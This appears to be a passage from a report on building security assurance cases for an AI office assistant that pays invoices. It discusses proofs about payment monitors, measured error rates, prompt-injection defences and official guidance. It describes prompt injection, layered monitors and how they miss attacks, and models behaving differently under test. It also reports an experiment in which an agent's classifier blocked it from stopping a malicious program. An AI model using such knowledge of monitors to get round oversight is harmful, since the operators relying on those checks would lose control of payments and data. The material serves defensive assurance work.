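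A user can confirm the single outcome of a one-off payment, but for a program that will run every month, somebody has to judge the specification itself, which is difficult even for experts. When people first formalised the security proof of CMAC, they couldn't express part of the written argument as it stood, and their theorem gives a weaker bound than the original. Anyone who relies on a machine-checked theorem therefore has to read exactly what it states.

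### How often models write correct specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models write code, specifications and proofs, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks in one attempt and a correct specification for 51.0%. A specification counted as correct if it ruled out wrong results and allowed right ones. The model produced a valid proof for only 3.6% of the tasks.

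Models do much better when people supply the specification and choose a language that automates more of the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which leaves much of the proof to automatic solvers, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

These figures come from models that are now more than a year old, and ShannonProver's results suggest that models have become much better at writing proofs since. The wrong specifications were a more dangerous weakness than the low proof rate, because the checker reports every failed proof but can't detect a wrong specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues could count the wrong specifications only because they had a reference specification for every task, which a user's everyday request doesn't have.

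### Cooperation and usefulness

A cautious checker refuses some harmless programs, and how many it refuses depends partly on how the model writes them. A design from 2026 pairs a "creative" AI system with a "boring" one. The creative system writes code, and the boring one has to prove that the code obeys a set of rules before an agent may run it. This works only if the creative system writes code with enough structure and documentation for a proof to be possible.

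An uncooperative model can't get harmful code past a sound checker, but it can make the arrangement useless by writing code that the checker can't verify. For example, the office assistant's model might write a short program that calls `pay` once with a supplier from the list, or a tangled one that has the same effect. Both are harmless, but the checker may be able to verify only the short one.

The same design's goal is a result that is both harmless and helpful. Some rules about harm are computable, but helpfulness has no computable definition for a general assistant. For example, if a user asks, "What is my next meeting?", the answer "The one after your current meeting" is true but useless, and no algorithm can identify every such answer.

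Proofs about the combined goal must therefore assume that a test of helpfulness exists, even though nobody can write it as a program. The designer can still treat the two conditions separately. For the office assistant, a checker can enforce the payment rules on every program the model writes, while the company measures how often the accepted programs do what employees wanted.

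## How the security argument changes

The evidence for the office assistant now consists of a proof about its payments, a label system that works if the labels are right, and test results for the model that chooses which invoices to pay. Someone at the company has to decide whether this evidence justifies switching the assistant on. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways make decisions like this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions that support it.

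### The parts of an assurance case

A claim is a statement specific enough that it could be false. "The assistant is secure" is too vague, but "the assistant pays only accounts on the supplier list" is specific enough. The evidence might be a proof, a test result or a code review. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are what else must be true for the argument to hold.

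For the supplier list, the evidence is the proof about the monitor's code. The argument is that the proof covers every request the monitor can receive, and that every payment passes through the monitor because only the monitor holds the bank password. The assumptions are that the operating system keeps the password from the assistant and that the list contains the right accounts. A sceptical reader can then look for a flaw in each of these separately.

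Engineers usually split a large claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence, and they often draw the result as a tree. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that the usual notations leave the analyst to work out the logic of the claims and what each piece of evidence covers. A tree can therefore look complete even if one branch uses a test of one company's assistant to support a claim about another's.

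*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. Most of the claims a company can defend about an agent are of the second kind.

### What a language model changes

Traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage each change. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), AI agents put all three assumptions in doubt. AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and the system may change faster than anyone can revise the argument by hand.

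Security claims also have to be about the whole system instead of a single component. The company can prove that "no email can cause a payment to an account outside the supplier list" without knowing what the model will do, whereas "the model ignores malicious emails" is a claim about a component that has no complete specification. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, calls component-level analysis insufficient because security risks often come from interactions between parts. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

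For example, suppose one part of the assistant labels each email by its sender, and another accepts account numbers from trusted senders. If a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's invoice, both parts work as designed, but the assistant still accepts the stranger's account number.

Zheng and Yang try to rule out such gaps by giving each control a contract. The contract lists what the control assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which fields it must not change and which changes it may make. Controls can be combined if the guarantees of earlier ones satisfy the assumptions of later ones. In their tests, the full set of checks stopped all 2,560 attacks, while the strongest incomplete set let 65.6% through. They built those attacks to exercise particular rules, and they state that the results do not estimate the probability of a real attack. An assurance case can cite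 the tests as evidence that the checks are in place, but not as a failure rate.

Each claim also needs a label for its kind of assurance: universal, conditional or measured. A sentence such as "the assistant pays approved suppliers for goods the user ordered" mixes two kinds and should be split into two claims. Otherwise a reader may take the proof about suppliers as support for the part about goods. Christodorescu and colleagues give a related warning that when a developer claims to have trained a model never to do something, the guarantee depends on the inputs and the surrounding context, however absolute the wording.

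Each claim should come with a list of the judgements and components it trusts, and what would be lost if each one failed. Zheng and Yang do this for the cryptographic keys in their design. A thief who gets a key that can grant authority defeats every guarantee that depends on that key. Getting an intermediate component's key lets the thief impersonate that component, but the other checks still apply. An office assistant needs a similar list for judgements made by models and by people.

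Finally, evidence about a model's behaviour has to specify the model, its instructions and tools, and the inputs it was given. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* rules out transferring evidence from one deployment to another. Under that rule, the company may use an attack success rate published by the model's developer to help choose a model, but not as the failure rate of its own assistant.

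### A small case for the office assistant

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the company replaces its monthly cap with a $500 limit on each payment, and the assistant makes 2,000 payment decisions a year. The top claim is that a year's wrong payments will cost no more than the owner has agreed to risk, and that the assistant will not send private mail to people who are not allowed to read it. Three smaller claims support it.

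| Claim | Kind | Evidence | What it trusts | Loss if that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment is at most $500 and goes to an account on the supplier list | Universal | Proof about the monitor | The monitor, the list and the machine they run on | All the money in the account |
| An email goes only to people permitted to read everything in it | Conditional | Proof about the label checks | The labels, as well as the code that checks them | Private mail, sent to an approved recipient |
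| The assistant pays the invoice that is really due | Measured | 1,000 test decisions with no error | The model's choice | Up to $500 per error |

Wrong labels weaken the email claim only to a limited extent, because the monitor enforces the assistant's list of approved recipients whatever the labels are. A wrong label could expose the manager's budget to the accountant but not to a stranger. The claim covers the contents of messages, but not what a recipient might infer from whether a message arrives.

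The condition that the labels are correct needs its own support. If ordinary code assigns them from the mail server's records, the company can review the code and check how the server authenticates senders. If a model assigns them, the condition depends on how often the model labels correctly, which is another measured rate that the case should include.

For the choice of invoice, 1,000 tests on past decisions with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar decisions is at most 0.3%, the limit calculated earlier.

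### What wrong payments could cost

Let *N* be the number of decisions in a year, *p* the failure rate and *c* the largest possible payment. Then

expected loss ≤ *N* · *p* · *c* = 2,000 × 0.003 × $500 = $3,000.

That is six failures, each costing at most $500. The proof establishes the $500 cap, and the 0.3% failure rate comes from the tests. Both are needed because without the cap, a single error could cost any amount.

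Whether the errors are independent affects the worst year but not the expected loss. If they are independent, more than ten failures will occur in only about 4% of years. If one supplier's new invoice layout causes an error every time, the errors will arrive together, and a bad year could have many more than ten failures.

None of this applies once attackers choose the inputs, because their invoices don't come from the distribution that the company tested. The company has no proof that the model gets any particular share of hostile invoices right, so it has to assume that every decision fails:

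2,000 × $500 = $1,000,000.

This is pessimistic because most suppliers are honest and the money can go only to listed accounts. It is also too optimistic in one respect, because an attacker can send extra invoices and the rules so far don't limit the assistant to 2,000 decisions.

A daily spending limit fixes both problems. If the monitor also blocks any payment that would bring the day's total above $500, the loss in a year is at most 365 × $500 = $182,500, however many invoices arrive and whatever the model decides.

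| Limit enforced by the monitor | Expected loss in ordinary use | Largest loss if every decision fails |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | At most $3,000 | $1,000,000 for 2,000 decisions, more if attackers add invoices |
| $500 per payment and $500 per day | At most $3,000 | $182,500 |
| $500 per payment and $10,000 per month | At most $3,000 | $120,000 |

Limiting the daily total cuts the million-dollar figure by 82% without any improvement to the model. However, 2,000 payments now have to fit into $182,500, an average of $91 each. If the company's invoices are larger, the limit will delay honest payments. An attacker can also use up a day's allowance just to disrupt payments. The monthly cap from earlier gives a lower yearly figure and leaves more room for a day with high spending, but it lets an attacker take $10,000 before anyone checks.

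The possible loss also depends on how soon someone checks for fraud. If an employee compares payments with deliveries once a week and stops the assistant at the first sign of fraud, the daily limit on total payments keeps the loss to $3,500. That figure holds only if the employee notices the fraud, so the security case should list her judgement as an assumption beside it.

### Why the failure rates of layers don't multiply

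Suppose the company adds a filter that scans incoming mail for injections, and a second model that reviews each payment. On a set of test attacks, the filter misses 5% and the reviewer misses 4%. It is tempting to multiply these and claim that only 0.2% of attacks get past both. The correct formula is

Pr[both miss] = Pr[filter misses] × Pr[reviewer misses, given that the filter missed].

The second factor is 4% only if the misses are independent. If every email that fools the reviewer also fools the filter, both miss 4% of the attacks, which is 20 times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying. Without evidence about the overlap, the company can claim only the better layer's miss rate, 4%. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* cites earlier work that makes the same point about safety arguments, where two different kinds of evidence for a claim may not support it independently.

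The company can justify a lower figure by running both layers on the same attacks and counting how many get past both. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, multiplying the two layers' miss rates would have given nearly the right answer, but no one could have known that without counting the attacks that both layers missed. Even then, the measured rate is valid only for attacks like those tested.

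Some layers don't back each other up at all. The filter may catch injected instructions but pass a false invoice that contains none, and the reviewer may do the reverse. The system then fails if either layer fails at its own job, and the union bound applies:

Pr[*A*₁ or *A*₂ or … or *A*ₙ] ≤ Pr[*A*₁] + Pr[*A*₂] + … + Pr[*A*ₙ].

This bound holds however the failures are correlated, because any overlap makes the sum larger than the true probability. It suits any claim that needs several judgements to be correct. Suppose a payment is right only if the model matches the invoice to an order (wrong 0.3% of the time), reads the amount correctly (wrong 0.2%) and detects duplicates (wrong 0.1%). At most 0.6% of decisions then contain an error, so the company should expect no more than 12 wrong payments a year, costing up to $6,000.

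A proved claim adds nothing to this sum as long as its assumptions hold. The monitor could still have a bug, but nobody has measured how likely that is, so a figure such as one in a million would be invented. It is more honest to list such assumptions separately, with the loss that would follow if each one failed, than to assign them probabilities and add those to the sum.

### What survives a model update

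When the company replaces its model, some of the evidence remains valid and some doesn't.

| Evidence | After a new model version | Other changes that require new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the payment limits | Still valid | A change to the monitor, the payment tool or the bank's interface |
| Proof about the label checks | Still valid | A change to the tracking code, or a tool that bypasses it |
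| Labels assigned by code | Still valid | A new source of data |
| Labels assigned by a model | Measure again, if that model changed | New instructions for the labelling model |
| Error rate in choosing invoices | Measure again | New instructions, tools or sampling settings, or a different mix of invoices |
| How often employees approve wrong payments | Measure again, since the new model may make less obvious mistakes | A redesigned confirmation screen |

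Where a design enforces its rules also affects whether its guarantees survive updates to the agent. Hempel and colleagues note that if a defence is built into the agent's own framework, its guarantees have to be re-established after every update. The confinement guarantees of their KAIROS monitor carry over to an updated agent, but the attack success rate they measured does not, because it depends on the agent and judge they tested.

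The old test invoices are still useful, even though the old results are no longer valid. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes regression testing, which checks that earlier fixes still work, and variant analysis, which tries new versions of known attacks. A new model that passes both has at least not reintroduced a known vulnerability.

Frequent updates also weaken the statistics. Suppose the developer releases a new version every month and the company runs 1,000 clean tests on each. Each 0.3% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 12 is wrong could be as high as 60%. To be 95% confident in all 12 together, the company has to reduce each limit's chance of being wrong to 0.42%, which takes about 1,825 clean tests per version. Over a year that is nearly 22,000 tests, each with a known correct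 answer.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return to one that behaved well. The evidence gathered about the old version applies again only if the operator restores the instructions, the tools and the assistant's memory along with the model. Otherwise, a false account number that the newer version saved would still be in memory.

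The case should list in advance the events that invalidate each claim, as *Accountable partial understanding* recommends. For the office assistant, these would include a new model, a new tool and a patch to the monitor. An eleventh wrong payment within a year could be another, because it would be unlikely if the 0.3% limit were right and the errors independent. After such an event, the company might require a person to approve every payment until it has repeated the tests. The payment limits stay in force throughout, unless the change affected the monitor.

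A security case can also stop being valid without any change to the model. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually start to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits its privileges. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs.

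### Official and industry guidance

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 consistently recommends against using a model's judgement as the only protection for a serious action. The recommendations differ on what to do when ordinary code can't make the decision.

The most sceptical view comes from David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. His December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by sending commands and data separately. A model doesn't separate the two, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may get direct use of every tool the model can call, and to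 constrain those tools with safeguards that don't use a model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't pay the company's invoices, so a model that has read a stranger's email couldn't either. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the office assistant from paying any emailed invoice until something outside the model endorsed it.

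Google's approach gives the model a larger role. Díaz and colleagues describe two layers. In the outer layer, ordinary code checks each action before it happens. Their example rule blocks any purchase above $500 and requires the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. The other layer uses models for tasks such as recognising attacks or predicting whether a plan will end badly. They consider this layer inadequate on its own for critical or irreversible actions, but they include it because fixed rules can't take context into account. For example, sending an email after reading a document could be what the user asked for or an act of data theft. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* quoted two Google employees describing a similar division, in which the model does the reasoning and the infrastructure enforces strict limits.

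Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule about combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, either by a person or by "another reliable means of validation". The office assistant appears to have all three. But Meta accepts an email agent that can send only to trusted recipients, so the assistant's approved recipients and supplier list arguably mean that it satisfies the rule. A dishonest supplier remains a danger. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to other security principles, and notes that a design can satisfy it and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. For now Meta prefers ordinary software checks and human approval,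 but it is also researching whether other models could give the approval, which would make the validation depend on a measured rate again.

The five countries' agencies are stricter about what agents are used for than about how they are designed. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, which, taken literally, excludes the office assistant because it handles private mail and money. Yet much of their advice concerns powerful agents, including a requirement that the designer or operator, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. A company could follow both parts of the advice by starting with an assistant that only drafts payments and extending its authority as evidence accumulates.

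The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. As of October 2026, the project proposed separate documents for single agents and for groups of agents, but NIST had not published detailed guidance on either. It had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The outline, a discussion draft (NIST, 2026), assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. An assurance case that relied on such a document would first have to show that those controls were in place. Even then, following the catalogue would be evidence that certain controls exist, and the company would still have to argue that they enforce its own policy.

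None of this guidance specifies a failure rate at which a model's judgement becomes good enough.

### The dispute over measured rates

Some security engineers would leave measured rates out of a security argument altogether, mainly because an attacker looks for the failures. Christodorescu and colleagues raised the same objection to a monitor that is right 99% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that test results for agents can change with small differences in wording, and that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. If so, the measured rate could be wrong even for ordinary inputs.

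Willison (2026) describes an experiment by Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that started a malicious program. The agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A simple error rate would hardly reflect this failure, because it would count one missed danger and one false alarm separately, although together they left the malicious program running. Willison agrees with Rehberger that an agent at risk of attack is safe only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords worth stealing.

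One reason to include error rates in a security argument is that sandboxes and fixed rules can't make every decision. A sandboxed assistant that is allowed to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one. Suppose one model chooses the wrong invoice 0.3% of the time and another does so 3% of the time. With the same monitor, both have a worst-case loss of $182,500, but in ordinary use the first model's errors cost up to $3,000 a year and the second's up to $30,000. An argument made only of proofs leaves out this difference, which matters to a company choosing between the two models.

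Rates also affect how much work an attack takes. Díaz and colleagues argue that model-based defences make attacks significantly harder and more expensive. If the monitor has already limited an attacker's gain to $500 a day, an attacker who needs weeks of work to find a successful email may not bother. But this is a prediction about attackers' motives, and an email that works on many companies is worth more effort.

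The objection is decisive when a rate supports a claim about attackers. It is much weaker when the claim is about accidents, the tests resemble ordinary use, and a proved limit covers the rest. An auditor who rejects all rates can delete the $3,000 line from the office assistant's case and still use the $182,500 line. The owner then has to decide whether the company could survive losing that much, and lower the daily total if not.
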